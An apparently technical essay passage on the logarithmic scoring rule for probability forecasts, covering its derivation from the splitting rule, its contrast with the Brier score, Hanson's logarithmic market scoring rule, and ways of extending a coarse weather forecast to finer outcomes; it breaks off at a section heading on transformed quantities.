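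Log scores correspond to code lengths, because an efficient code for a forecast represents an outcome of probability p with about −log₂ p binary digits. In the first season of the main example, an observer could send 0 for dry and 1 for wet, and on wet days add a second digit for rain or snow. Dry days then take one digit and wet days two, matching the fine model's log scores of 1 and 2 bits. Real strings have whole numbers of digits, so the match is exact in general only if the theory allows fractional lengths, as Harremoës (2015) notes in *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency*.

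Averaging the splitting rule over the true probabilities q gives

expected fine score = expected coarse score + Σ_A q(A) × (expected score within A).

For the fine model in the first season, this gives 1.0 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, because the dry cell contains a single outcome and adds nothing. In the wetter season, the sum is 0.469 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.369 bits.

The entropy splits in the same way, so subtracting it leaves a splitting rule for excess scores:

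fine excess = coarse excess + Σ_A q(A) × (excess within A).

For the model that gave dry 0.5, rain 0.4 and snow 0.1, the excess of 0.161 bits comes entirely from the wet cell, where the excess is 0.322 bits but applies on only half the days. An evaluator can separate the actual scores in the same way without knowing the true probabilities, because the rule holds on every occasion.

The rule also works over many stages. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives the example of a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results, too many to list. A forecaster can instead give probabilities for each round's matches once the previous round is over. If the forecaster treats the matches within a round as independent, the 63 log scores add up to the log score for the complete set of results.

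### Why only the logarithm has this property

Suppose a scoring rule is defined for every finite set of outcomes and gives a finite penalty whenever the actual outcome had a positive forecast probability. If it also obeys the splitting rule for every partition, gives the same penalty when outcomes are renamed, and meets a mild regularity condition, then the penalty must be logarithmic.

Under the splitting rule, if a partition puts all outcomes in one cell, the score of any forecast equals the score for that cell, which has probability 1, plus the score of the same forecast again. A forecast that assigns probability 1 to what happens must therefore have a penalty of zero.

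Next, we divide the outcomes into two cells, one containing only the outcome that happened and the other containing the rest. If the forecast probability of the actual outcome was p, the coarse forecast assigns p to the first cell and 1 − p to the second. The forecast within the first cell is certain and correct, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore depends only on p, and we can write it as g(p).

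Now suppose that the realised cell had probability a, and that the actual outcome had conditional probability b within it. The outcome's overall probability was ab, so

g(ab) = g(a) + g(b).

Let c = g(1/2). Then g(1/4) = 2c, g(1/8) = 3c, and in general g(2^(−t)) = tc for every fraction t. To cover the remaining values, assume that penalties are never negative. Then g(ab) is at least g(a), so a lower probability never gets a lower penalty. Each remaining value lies between values already known, as close together as we like, so

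g(p) = −c log₂ p.

If the constant c isn't zero, it only sets the unit. We didn't assume in the proof that the score is proper, but the resulting score is strictly proper for any positive c.

Some regularity condition is needed because turning products into sums doesn't by itself determine the logarithm. In the online discussion *It is a deductive fact that no other scoring rule could possibly*, a commenter shows this by constructing a different function that also turns products into sums. The commenter uses the axiom of choice to write each logarithm as a combination of basis numbers with rational coefficients, then deletes one term. The resulting function is discontinuous and isn't proper, so it has no practical use.

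Polson and Zantedeschi derive the log score from three axioms: strict propriety, locality and aggregation coherence. Locality requires the score to depend only on the probability of the actual outcome, and aggregation coherence is the splitting rule. Locality is redundant because it follows from applying the splitting rule to the partition that isolates the actual outcome. Strict propriety can replace the regularity condition because, under any proper score for two outcomes, raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome never raises the penalty.

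In their proof, they first try to obtain the logarithm from locality and propriety with two outcomes. This fails because the Brier score also depends on a single probability in that case and meets the condition they derive. The theorem still holds because they next apply the splitting rule, which together with continuity is enough to give the logarithm.

With three or more outcomes, locality and strict propriety are enough without the splitting rule. This is the theorem of Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, for smooth scores. McCutcheon credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with an earlier version from 1966 and gives a short proof. Let f(p) be the penalty, and let the true probabilities be p₁, p₂ and p₃. A forecaster who reports x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂ expects a penalty of

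p₁ f(x₁) + p₂ f(x₂) + p₃ f(1 − x₁ − x₂).

Because the score is proper, the expected score is lowest at the true probabilities. Setting the derivatives there to zero gives p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂) = p₃ f′(p₃). This must hold for all possible probabilities, so p f′(p) is constant and f is a multiple of the logarithm. McCutcheon shows the same result without derivatives, requiring only that f falls as the probability rises and is zero at certainty.

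The splitting rule has an older counterpart in information theory. Shannon required the entropy of a choice made in stages to equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the later ones. Polson and Zantedeschi call their coherence axiom the predictive analogue of Shannon's. Their axiom is stronger because it applies to the score on each occasion and to incorrect forecasts, while Shannon's applies only to an average under known probabilities.

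Gagné and Panangaden (2017), in *A Categorical Characterization of Relative Entropy on Standard Borel Spaces*, reach a similar result for the excess score using category theory, the mathematics of objects and the maps between them. Each map in their framework combines a way of merging outcomes with a hypothesis about how probability divides within each merged cell. They assign each map a number, its error, and impose four conditions:

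- The errors of two successive maps add up.
- The error of a map is the average of its errors within the cells, weighted by the cells' true probabilities.
- A correct hypothesis has zero error.
- The error cannot jump upwards in the limit when a sequence of distributions and hypotheses converges.

Only multiples of the excess log score satisfy all four conditions. Baez and Fritz proved this for finite sets, and Gagné and Panangaden extended it to a broad class of spaces that includes continuous quantities. The additivity condition makes a forecaster indifferent between predicting two experiments together and predicting the first, then the second given each possible result of the first. The limit condition serves the same purpose as regularity. Baez and Fritz found an assignment that meets the other three conditions but isn't a multiple of the excess log score.

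### Merging never raises the excess log score

The splitting rule for excess scores has an immediate consequence. The excess within each cell is zero or positive, because the log score is proper, so

coarse excess ≤ fine excess.

This is the data-processing inequality. The two sides are equal when the forecast divides probability correctly within every cell that can occur. For example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for dry, 0.25 for rain and 0.25 for snow, and a model forecasts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The model correctly gives rain and snow equal probability, so its excess is 0.029 bits both before and after they are merged.

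The inequality also holds when outcomes are recorded with errors. Suppose a station records one snowy day in ten as rain, and the evaluator adjusts each forecast for this known error rate. The same error rate applies under the forecast and the true distribution, so the excess for pairs of actual and recorded weather equals the excess for the actual weather alone. Dropping the actual weather merges pairs with the same record, so the excess for the recorded weather cannot be larger.

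An evaluator can therefore treat a model's excess on coarse outcomes as a lower bound on its excess on finer ones. This does not hold for the difference between two imperfect models. On all three outcomes, the model that gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 is worse by 0.035 bits than one that gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, whose excess is 0.126 bits. Merging rain and snow removes the first model's excess, which reverses the ranking and widens the gap to 0.126 bits.

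### Why merging can raise the excess Brier score

For the forecast of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the excess Brier score is

0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015.

After rain and snow are merged, the forecast is 0.6 and 0.4 against a truth of 0.5 and 0.5, and the excess becomes

0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Merging the two wet outcomes raises the forecast's excess by a third, even though it only removes detail and adds no new error. The wet cell's total error is 0.1 in both cases, but with three outcomes it is split into two errors of 0.05, whose squares add up to 0.005, half of the 0.01 from a single error of 0.1. If the wet cell contained ten equally likely kinds of weather, and the model still divided its probability evenly among them, the wet part would contribute 0.001 instead of the 0.01 it contributes when merged.

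Squaring also changes the weights in the splitting rule. Let q(A) be the true probability of a cell, and let r_k be the conditional probabilities within it. The squared probabilities within the cell sum to q(A)² Σ r_k², so the Brier entropy satisfies

fine entropy = coarse entropy + Σ_A q(A)² × (entropy within A).

In the first season, this gives 0.5 + 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.625. The corresponding log score formula replaces q(A)² with q(A), the share of days on which the detail within A matters. The squared weights also apply to the excess when a model's coarse probabilities are right. If the coarse probabilities are wrong too, the coarse and conditional errors interact, and the excess doesn't separate into a coarse part and a conditional part.

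The squared weights make detail within rare cells count for little. If one day in ten is wet, the excess from confusing rain and snow has a weight of only 0.01 in the Brier score, although the distinction matters on a tenth of all days. Scoring the conditional forecast separately on wet days and averaging the result over all days would give that excess ten times as much weight.

The Brier scores of the coarse and conditional forecasts also fail to add up to the score of the full forecast on individual occasions. Polson and Zantedeschi take three outcomes with forecast probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and merge the last two. If the second outcome occurs, the full forecast scores 0.78. The coarse forecast scores 0.5, and the conditional forecast, which gives the second and third outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, scores 0.32, for a total of 0.82.

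Such differences can change a ranking. In an example of McCutcheon's, one forecaster gives rain a 1/2 chance in New York and a 1/2 chance in Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. If each city is scored with the one-term version of the Brier score, where lower is better, and the results are added, the first forecaster gets 0.5 and the second 0.484, so the second wins. If the forecasts are scored on the four combinations of weather in the two cities, the first gets 0.75 and the second 0.844, so the first wins. The log score is 2 bits for the first and 1.91 bits for the second by either method, so the second wins both times.

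Every strictly proper alternative to the log score has similar failures when there are three or more outcomes. Harremoës calls a transformation of the outcomes sufficient for two distributions if some reverse transformation, possibly a random one, recovers both. Merging rain and snow into "wet" is sufficient for the truth and the 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 forecast, because splitting "wet" evenly between rain and snow recovers both distributions. Harremoës proves that if sufficient transformations never change a proper rule's excess score, that excess must be a multiple of the excess log score.

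The proof again shows why locality need not be assumed separately. Suppose one outcome is certain to occur, and the forecast probabilities of all the others are replaced by their average. This transformation is sufficient because the total probability of those other outcomes can be divided again in its original proportions. The excess therefore stays the same, so it cannot depend on how the forecast distributed probability among the outcomes that didn't occur.

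Harremoës (2017) proves in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* that requiring sufficiency is equivalent to requiring that no transformation ever raises the excess. The second requirement implies the first because a sufficient transformation can be reversed, and if neither it nor its reverse can raise the excess, neither can lower it. Any strictly proper score that doesn't meet the sufficiency requirement must therefore have cases in which merging or randomly reassigning outcomes raises the excess. With only two outcomes, these transformations never raise the Brier score's excess, because they can't widen the gap between the forecast and true probabilities.

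None of this makes the Brier score unfair when two models forecast the same outcomes.

### Objections to the log score

McCutcheon argues that these properties make the log score clearly the best choice for general use. Public forecasting sites differ in which score they use. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Most objections to the log score concern either how it treats very small probabilities or the fact that it ignores the probabilities assigned to outcomes that didn't happen.

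A forecast gets an infinite penalty if it assigns zero probability to an event that happens. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that this makes it an "unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible. McCutcheon replies that the penalty is deserved, since someone who really gave the event no chance would bet against it at any odds. Forecasters can also easily avoid an infinite penalty, because assigning the event a probability of even one in a trillion limits the penalty to about 40 bits.

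This is a good reply for people who choose their probabilities deliberately, but models can produce zeros by accident. If a model estimates probabilities by counting simulations, and none of its 50 runs produces snow, it gives snow a probability of zero. One snowy day then makes its average score infinite, however well it did on the other days.

Capping the penalty breaks the splitting rule. Suppose an evaluator treats every probability below 1% as 1%, which limits the penalty to 6.64 bits. If a cell has a probability of 5% and the outcome within it has a conditional probability of 5%, the penalty is 4.32 bits at each stage, or 8.64 in total, but the capped score for the complete outcome is 6.64. The capped score is also improper, because a forecaster can move probability away from outcomes already below 1% without increasing the penalty if they occur. It's better for modellers to smooth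 their forecasts beforehand, so that every outcome has a positive probability and the total is still 1. The log score of the smoothed forecast is proper and follows the splitting rule.

Selten also complained that the log score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, which theory can seldom tell apart. McCutcheon considers a coin with a small chance of landing on its edge or giving no result. If that chance is 10⁻⁵, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ scores only about 0.00015 bits per toss worse on average than the true probability, because the event is so rare. That average holds over a very long run, however. If the event happened once in 100 tosses, the lower forecast would score 16.6 bits worse in total, or 0.166 bits per toss, which is more than the 0.126-bit difference between the two weather models on dry/wet. The event has only about one chance in a thousand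 of appearing in 100 tosses, but evaluators should check whether a few cases account for most of a difference in scores.

When an outcome space has many small cells, as in the tournament, tiny probabilities are easier to justify. A complete set of results might have a probability below one in a billion, but the forecaster can calculate that figure from ordinary probabilities for each match.

Selten also objected that the log score treats errors asymmetrically. He thought that if one of two theories is right, the wrong one should be equally far from the truth whichever it is. The Brier excess has this symmetry. Under the log score, a forecast of 1/2 has an excess of 0.189 bits when the true chance is 1/4, but a forecast of 1/4 has an excess of 0.208 bits when the true chance is 1/2.

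McCutcheon answers by giving each of these forecasters a correct forecast of the other's event, where the two events are independent. Their original errors haven't changed, but their expected Brier scores on the four combinations of the two events are 48/64 and 49/64, so the symmetry disappears. The log excesses remain 0.189 and 0.208. The symmetry therefore depends on the choice of outcome space. This counts against the Brier score only for people who already think that adding a correct, independent forecast should leave the excess unchanged.

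A more practical concern is that the log score ignores near misses. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 12 °C, and two forecasts both give 0.4 to the band from 10 to 15. One puts the remaining 0.6 in the neighbouring bands, while the other puts it below freezing and above 30. Both get a log score of 1.32 bits, although most users would prefer the first. The Brier score also ignores the distance between outcomes. If each forecast divides the 0.6 evenly between two bands, both score 0.54. Distance-sensitive scores such as the CRPS favour the first forecast.

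The Brier score rewards spreading the remaining probability evenly among the outcomes that did not occur. The philosopher James Joyce once defended a general requirement of this kind, that if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, their average should be more accurate than either. The log score fails this requirement with three outcomes. If the first outcome occurs, the log score is the same for forecasts of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and their average, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15).

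McCutcheon uses similar numbers to argue that a score shouldn't depend on how evenly a forecaster spreads probability over the outcomes that didn't happen. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy's probability of a six, given that the die is rolled, is 1/3, and Beatrice's is 1/2. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a roll that never happened. Their log scores are equal.

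This argument is convincing for the coin and die, where the outcome gives no information about the untested opinion. It is less convincing for temperature, where putting probability on 14 °C is useful to someone preparing for 12 °C. Over many occasions, the log score does penalise misplaced probability, because a model that misplaces it gives too little probability to the outcomes that occur. But the score may rank two imperfect models differently from a user who cares about the size of errors. The splitting rule implies locality, so anyone who wants near misses to count on each occasion has to give up exact addition across levels of detail.

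### Conditional bets in prediction markets

The economist Robin Hanson found a use for the same property in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. A market on combinations of events needs a price for every combination, and few combinations would attract enough traders for a matching bet. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, solves this with a market scoring rule. The market always displays a full set of probabilities, and anyone can change them. If a trader changes the probability of the eventual outcome x from p_old(x) to p_new(x), the trader receives

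b × log₂(p_new(x) / p_old(x)),

where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative amount is a loss. This is the improvement in log score over the previous forecast. When the payments to successive traders are added, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts.

If the opening probabilities are correct, the sponsor's expected cost is at most b times their entropy. Running one market on all combinations of several variables doesn't raise this limit above the total for separate markets, because the joint entropy of the variables is at most the sum of their separate entropies. For example, three days that each have an independent 50% chance of rain have a total entropy of 3 bits, whether the sponsor runs three separate markets or one market on all eight combinations.

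The splitting rule matters when someone bets on one event given another. Suppose the market probabilities are 0.5 for a dry Monday, 0.25 for rain on both Monday and Tuesday, and 0.25 for rain on Monday only. A trader thinks that if it rains on Monday, the chance of rain on Tuesday is 0.8, and changes the last two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1. The trader gains 0.678b if it rains on both days and loses 1.322b if it rains only on Monday. If Monday is dry, the trader neither gains nor loses, because the probability of that outcome is still 0.5.

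In a market based on the Brier score, the same change would worsen the score for a dry Monday from 0.375 to 0.42, so the trader would lose money if Monday were dry, despite expressing no new opinion about Monday. The market could offer a bet that neither gains nor loses money if Monday is dry, but raising the chance of rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday to 80% would then reduce the probability of rain on Monday from 50% to 47.2%. Hanson proves that with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule always leaves the probability of the condition unchanged in such bets.

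The logarithmic rule also preserves other relationships between events. If market prices imply that rain on Wednesday is independent of rain on Monday once Tuesday's weather is known, a bet on Tuesday's weather given Monday's preserves that independence. Specialists can therefore correct the probabilities they know about without accidentally changing others. Hanson calls this property modularity.

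The remaining difficulty is computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added yes/no event, and updating all the probabilities can take impractically long in the worst case. Hanson and several colleagues therefore used Bayes nets, which represent a large joint distribution through a limited number of direct dependencies between variables. Hanson's slides *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* describe DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013 with funding from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It had about 100 claims open at a time and about 300 users a month. The slides also describe plans for a successor, SciCast, which would cover science and technology and have about ten times as many claims and users.

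## Extending the coarser model to the finer outcomes

Scoring two models on their shared outcomes gives the finer one no credit for telling rain from snow. An evaluator who wants to reward that ability can extend the coarser forecast instead, then score both models on the finer outcomes. This requires an extension rule, which assigns each finer outcome x in a cell A a share s(x | A) of the cell's probability. The shares in each cell add up to 1, and the extended forecast is

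p(x) = p(A) × s(x | A).

Khawaja, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2023) propose comparing earthquake forecasts this way in *Multi-Resolution Grids in Earthquake Forecasting*. They recommend maps with small cells where earthquakes are common and large cells elsewhere, so competing models may use different grids for the same region. To compare two such models, they would divide a large cell's expected number of earthquakes among the smaller cells in proportion to area, which they call "the simplest assumption reflecting the level of knowledge". They advise against merging the small cells, because a model built from detailed data would then lose its advantage.

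A coarser model can still score better than a finer one after its forecast is spread evenly over the finer outcomes. Khawaja and colleagues built two forecasts from the same 37 years of earthquakes worldwide, one on 4.2 million small cells and the other on 8,089 cells of varying size. The forecast with fewer cells scored better on the earthquakes of 2014 to 2019. Most of the 4.2 million cells had no recorded earthquakes to estimate a rate from.

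### An example in which the rule decides the winner

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for dry, 0.45 for rain and 0.05 for snow. A fine model gives 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04, and a coarse model gives 0.5 each to dry and wet. On dry/wet, the coarse model matches the true probabilities and scores 1.000 bits, against the fine model's 1.029. But the fine model divides wet days correctly, nine to one in favour of rain, and it scores 1.264 bits on all three outcomes.

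If the evaluator splits the coarse model's wet probability evenly, its forecast becomes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and scores 1.5 bits, which is worse than the fine model's score. If the evaluator splits it nine to one, the forecast matches the truth and scores 1.234 bits, which is 0.029 bits better than the fine model's score.

| Rain's share of the wet probability | Coarse model, extended (bits) | Fine model (bits) | Winner |
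|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.500 | 1.264 | fine, by 0.236 |
| 70% | 1.318 | 1.264 | fine, by 0.054 |
| 80% | 1.261 | 1.264 | coarse, by 0.003 |
| 90% | 1.234 | 1.264 | coarse, by 0.029 |
| 99% | 1.339 | 1.264 | fine, by 0.075 |

The coarse model wins if rain's share is between about 79% and 96%. By the splitting rule for log scores, its extended score minus the fine model's score is

(difference on the coarse outcomes) + Σ_A q(A) × (score of the extension rule within A − score of the fine model within A).

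The first term is −0.029 bits here under every rule. The second depends on the evaluator's choice of shares, and the coarse modeller has no influence on it.

### Where the shares can come from

An even split is the extension with the highest entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a reason for choosing it, based on a game. A forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set, and an opponent picks the member of that set that gives the forecaster the worst expected score. Under the log score, and under general conditions on the set, the maximum-entropy forecast has the best worst case. In the example, an even split has an expected score of 1.5 bits however wet days divide between rain and snow. A nine-to-one split in favor of rain would have an expected score of 2.661 bits if every wet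 day brought snow.

Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they warn that all such worst-case approaches have problems. In a mild climate, for example, splitting the probability evenly between rain and snow protects against all-snow winters that never happen, but it gives the coarse model a worse score on every rainy day than a split favouring rain would.

Using past frequencies avoids this problem. If 18 of the last 20 wet days were rainy, the evaluator assigns 90% of the wet probability to rain. The record should predate the test period, or the extended model will be built using the outcomes it is tested on. A short record can also miss a rare outcome. If snow's true share of wet days is 10%, the chance of seeing no snow in 20 independent wet days is 12%. Adding one to each count keeps snow's share above zero. With 20 rainy days and no snow on record, rain's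 share is then 21/22, or 95%, and the coarse model still scores better.

The evaluator could improve these shares by letting them vary with the month or the temperature. Chang and Fung (2013) observe in *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* that dividing a state into finer ones introduces information, so someone has to judge the weights of the finer states. But the more information the evaluator adds, the more the extended score reflects the evaluator's own forecasting skill.

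A shared reference model, such as a public climate model, can supply the shares instead. A version of the maximum entropy method picks the extension closest to the reference in relative entropy, which is another name for the excess log score. By the splitting rule, this extension has the same conditional probabilities as the reference. The fine model then gets credit for detail only where its odds of rain against snow are better than the reference's.

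The evaluator can also borrow the fine model's own conditional probabilities. Let f be the fine model and c the coarse one. On a day when x happens and lies in cell A, the extended model's log score minus the fine model's is

−log₂ c(A) − log₂ f(x | A) + log₂ f(A) + log₂ f(x | A) = log₂(f(A)/c(A)).

The rain/snow detail cancels, leaving exactly the difference between the models' scores on dry/wet. This rule is safe but adds nothing, since the evaluator could get the same result by merging rain and snow.

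The cancellation is specific to the log score. Suppose the two models keep their forecasts in the first season of the main example, when the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. On dry/wet, the coarse model is exactly right and the fine model has an excess Brier score of 0.02. With the fine model's nine-to-one odds, the coarse model's forecast becomes 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Its excess Brier score on three outcomes is then 0.08, so the fine model scores better with 0.066. Both models split the wet probability at the same wrong odds, but the fine model's wet probability is smaller, which makes its errors for rain and snow smaller in total. Under the log score, the coarse model would still be better by 0.029 bits.

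### Even splits depend on the list of outcomes

The probabilities an even split gives depend on how someone has listed the outcomes, so it is less neutral than it seems. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, describe an object about which we know nothing. If the vocabulary has only "colourful" and "not colourful", maximum entropy gives colourful a probability of 1/2. If it instead has separate yes/no terms for red, blue and green, and colourful means any of them, seven of the eight combinations are colourful, so the probability becomes 7/8.

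The same effect can change which of the two weather models scores better. Suppose the evaluator's list of wet outcomes has four kinds of rain and one of snow. An even split gives each kind a fifth of the wet probability, so rain gets 80% of it in total. The coarse model then wins by 0.003 bits, whereas it lost by 0.236 bits when the list had one kind of rain.

The same question arises with maps. Khawaja and colleagues use a web map that divides each square tile into four smaller ones. For the tile north of the equator and east of Greenwich, splitting the probability equally gives each smaller tile 25%. Splitting it by true area gives the two southern tiles 46% each and the two northern ones 4% each, because the map enlarges regions near the pole. Spreading probability uniformly within a numerical bin also depends on the scale, since a uniform distribution over wind speed is not uniform over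 wind power.

Halpern and Koller show that if a method ignores irrelevant information and its answers never depend on the description, it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically from the premises. From the coarse forecast, it could conclude only that rain has a probability between 0 and 0.5. They see the choice of vocabulary as carrying information, and they propose a compromise based on relative entropy, in which the answers stay the same under a limited class of changes in description. Unlike an even split, a reference model that gives rain 90% of the wet probability still gives it 90% when rain is divided into four kinds.

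### The extension as a code for the remaining detail

Log scores correspond to code lengths, so an extension rule is also a code for the detail that the coarse forecast omits. Its score within a cell is the number of binary digits needed to encode that detail. Scoring both models on the fine outcomes compares the lengths of two messages, each of which is enough to reconstruct the whole weather record.

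With an even split, the message gives the outcome's position in a numbered list of the cell's members. Ignoring rounding, this takes log₂ *n* bits for a cell with *n* members. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* uses such an index, called the data-to-model code, to describe a string of digits once the receiver knows a set that contains it. Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, applies the idea to partitions. The description of a string gives the partition, the cell that contains the string, and the string's position in that cell. For example, if we group eight-digit binary strings by their number of ones, 28 strings have two ones, so the position of each takes log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits.

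This theory treats the position as noise, with no pattern that would allow a shorter code. The division of wet days into rain and snow does have a pattern, because rain is much more common. Suppose 200 days in the example's climate include 100 dry days, 90 rainy ones and 10 snowy ones. The fine model uses 205.9 bits for dry/wet and 46.9 for the detail, a total of 252.8. The coarse model uses 200 bits for dry/wet. An even code for the detail adds 100 bits, one for each wet day, bringing the total to 300. A nine-to-one code adds only 46.9, bringing it to 246.9.

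A code can also estimate the shares as it goes. Suppose that after n wet days, r of them rainy, it gives rain a share of (r + 1)/(n + 2). The detail then takes 50.6 bits, regardless of the order of rain and snow. This is 3.7 bits more than with the nine-to-one code, but the coarse model's total of 250.6 bits is still 2.2 bits below the fine model's. The rule uses no earlier record and no information from the fine model, so it avoids the main practical objection to using past frequencies.

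### What the coarse modeller can be held to

A modeller who forecasts only dry or wet may know a great deal about snow. Her client may manage storm drains, for example, and have asked only about wet days. If we split her probability of wet evenly between rain and snow, we score her as though she had claimed that the two were equally likely.

Giving rain and snow equal probability is a strong assumption, even for a modeller who knows nothing about snow. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended equal probabilities on the grounds of extreme caution about accuracy. *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) objects that they make it impossible to learn from experience. For instance, a modeller who gives equal probability to every possible sequence of rain and snow over 100 wet days must still give even odds on the last day after 99 days of rain, when a person who started out ignorant would long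 since have come to expect rain.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents a partial forecast without filling in the missing part. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. It restricts the features it describes and assigns no probabilities to the rest. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a simple version for binary outcomes, in which the model gives an interval for a probability. In the weather example, the coarse model corresponds to the set of all forecasts that give dry a probability of 0.5. The truth is in that set, so the coarse model is correct about what it describes, while the fine model is wrong. Kosoy proves that some forecasting method converges to every true model in any given countable collection of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions.

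A modeller with such a set of beliefs has a separate expected score for each distribution in the set (*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, 2025). If the evaluator splits her probability of a wet day nine to one between rain and snow, her expected score ranges from 1.076 bits, if all wet days are rainy, to 2.661 bits, if all are snowy. An even split gives her a single expected score of 1.5 bits, but she didn't endorse that split either.

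Researchers who combine forecasts face a similar problem when some models, called sleeping experts, make no prediction on some occasions. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2025), in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II*, combine temperature forecasts for 33 weather stations. They use some biased forecasts only when these seem likely to help, for example in a cold spell that the other models fail to predict. At other times they assign the sleeping expert the combined forecast and that forecast's loss. With this "abstention trick", abstaining neither improves nor worsens a model's performance relative to the others' average.

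*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) compares each expert with the combined forecast only on the steps when that expert makes a forecast. Under the log score with N experts, a suitable combination's total loss on those steps exceeds the expert's by at most log₂ N bits. For the weather models, we can divide each wet day into two steps, dry or wet and then rain or snow. The coarse model makes no forecast at the second step, so the combination uses the fine model's odds there. Over the 200 days above, the combination's total loss is at most 200 + 1 + 46.9 = 247.9 bits, about 5 fewer than the fine model's alone. Assuming that the coarse model agrees with the fine model's odds for rain or snow is therefore a good way to combine the two, but it gives the fine model no credit for its detail when they are compared.

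Sometimes a finer outcome lies outside every cell because the modeller never thought of it. If a forecaster in the tropics lists only dry and rain, no extension rule applies to snow, because no cell's probability includes it. Economists have proposed that when people become aware of new possibilities, the ratios between their old probabilities should stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) discusses this principle, which is called reverse Bayesianism. A forecast of 0.6 for dry and 0.4 for rain would become 0.57 and 0.38 if snow received 0.05. The principle doesn't determine how much probability snow should receive.

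There is one good argument for scoring modellers on an extended forecast. If the evaluator announces the extension rule in advance and uses a strictly proper score, a forecaster with definite opinions about rain and snow cannot expect to gain by withholding them, because she could have reported the extended forecast herself. The exception is a forecaster who thinks the rule uses better information than she has, for example from a good reference model.

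The fairest use of an extension is to answer a practical question. A road authority that needs to know about snow and will split the coarse forecast by local frequencies should score the forecast with that split. The score then measures the model and the split together. Polson and Zantedeschi warn that comparisons involving grouped incomes or survey answers can become "artifacts of reporting conventions" if the score does not satisfy the splitting rule. The log score satisfies it, but comparisons based on it can still depend on a convention when the evaluator has to supply the missing shares.

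### Best-case and worst-case extensions

An evaluator who can't justify a single rule for extending the coarse model can consider all possible extensions. In *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, Pérez Carballo (2023) does this for a related philosophical purpose, using the best and worst expected values over every extension of a forecast to define upper and lower expected epistemic utility. Here, the same approach gives a range for the coarse model's score.

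The worst cases are extreme extensions like those in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, which put a cell's entire probability on one of its members. If the evaluator gives the whole wet probability to snow, the log score becomes infinite on the first rainy day. A coarse model therefore can't outscore a finer model under every extension, however good its dry/wet forecast is. A weighted average of the best and worst cases, which Pérez Carballo also considers, doesn't help under the log score, because any positive weight on an infinite penalty makes the average infinite.

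The best case is more informative because merging outcomes never raises the excess log score. No extension can therefore have a smaller excess than the coarse forecast has on its own outcomes, and a fine model with a smaller excess than that on the fine outcomes beats every extension. In the first season, the exact model beats them all, with an excess of 0 against the coarse model's 0.126 bits. The fine model in this example doesn't, because its excess is 0.029 bits and the coarse model's is 0.

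Evaluators don't know the true probabilities, but they can calculate the best fixed split for a given record from the frequencies in that record. With this split, the coarse model's total for the 200 days above is 246.9 bits. A fine model with a lower total would beat every fixed split, but this fine model's total is 252.8 bits.

A rule that used hindsight could score better still, by giving a cell's entire probability each day to whichever of its outcomes occurred. The extended log score would then equal the coarse model's raw score, which is 1.000 bits a day in the example. Comparing raw log scores therefore treats the coarse model as if it had perfect foresight about rain and snow. If a fine model has the lower raw log score even so, it scores better under every extension, and the evaluator doesn't need to choose one.

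The evaluator can usually narrow the range with local knowledge. If weather records support any share of rain from 80% to 95%, the coarse model's extended score in the example lies between 1.234 and 1.261 bits, which is better than the fine model's score across that whole range. If the records support any share from 60% to 95%, the extended score can be as high as 1.398 bits, and either model could score better on the three outcomes.

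## Comparing densities with probabilities for bins

The finest partition of a continuous quantity has a separate outcome for every value. A model can't give every value a positive probability, so it gives a density instead. In Waghmare and Ziegel's general form of the log score, p is a density relative to a reference measure. For a list of outcomes, the reference measure counts them, and p is an ordinary probability. For a continuous quantity, the reference measure is length, area or volume. Scores based on different reference measures are not comparable, even though the formula looks the same.

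### Why a log density is not a log probability

A log probability never exceeds zero, but a log density can, as with the forecast spread over half a degree in the opening examples. Changing the unit also shifts a log density by a fixed amount. One degree Celsius covers 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, so converting a temperature forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides its density by 1.8. This lowers its log density by ln 1.8 = 0.588 nats per forecast, or about 215 nats over a year of daily forecasts. If two models use the same unit, the shift cancels in the difference between their scores.

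### Models of a transformed quantity

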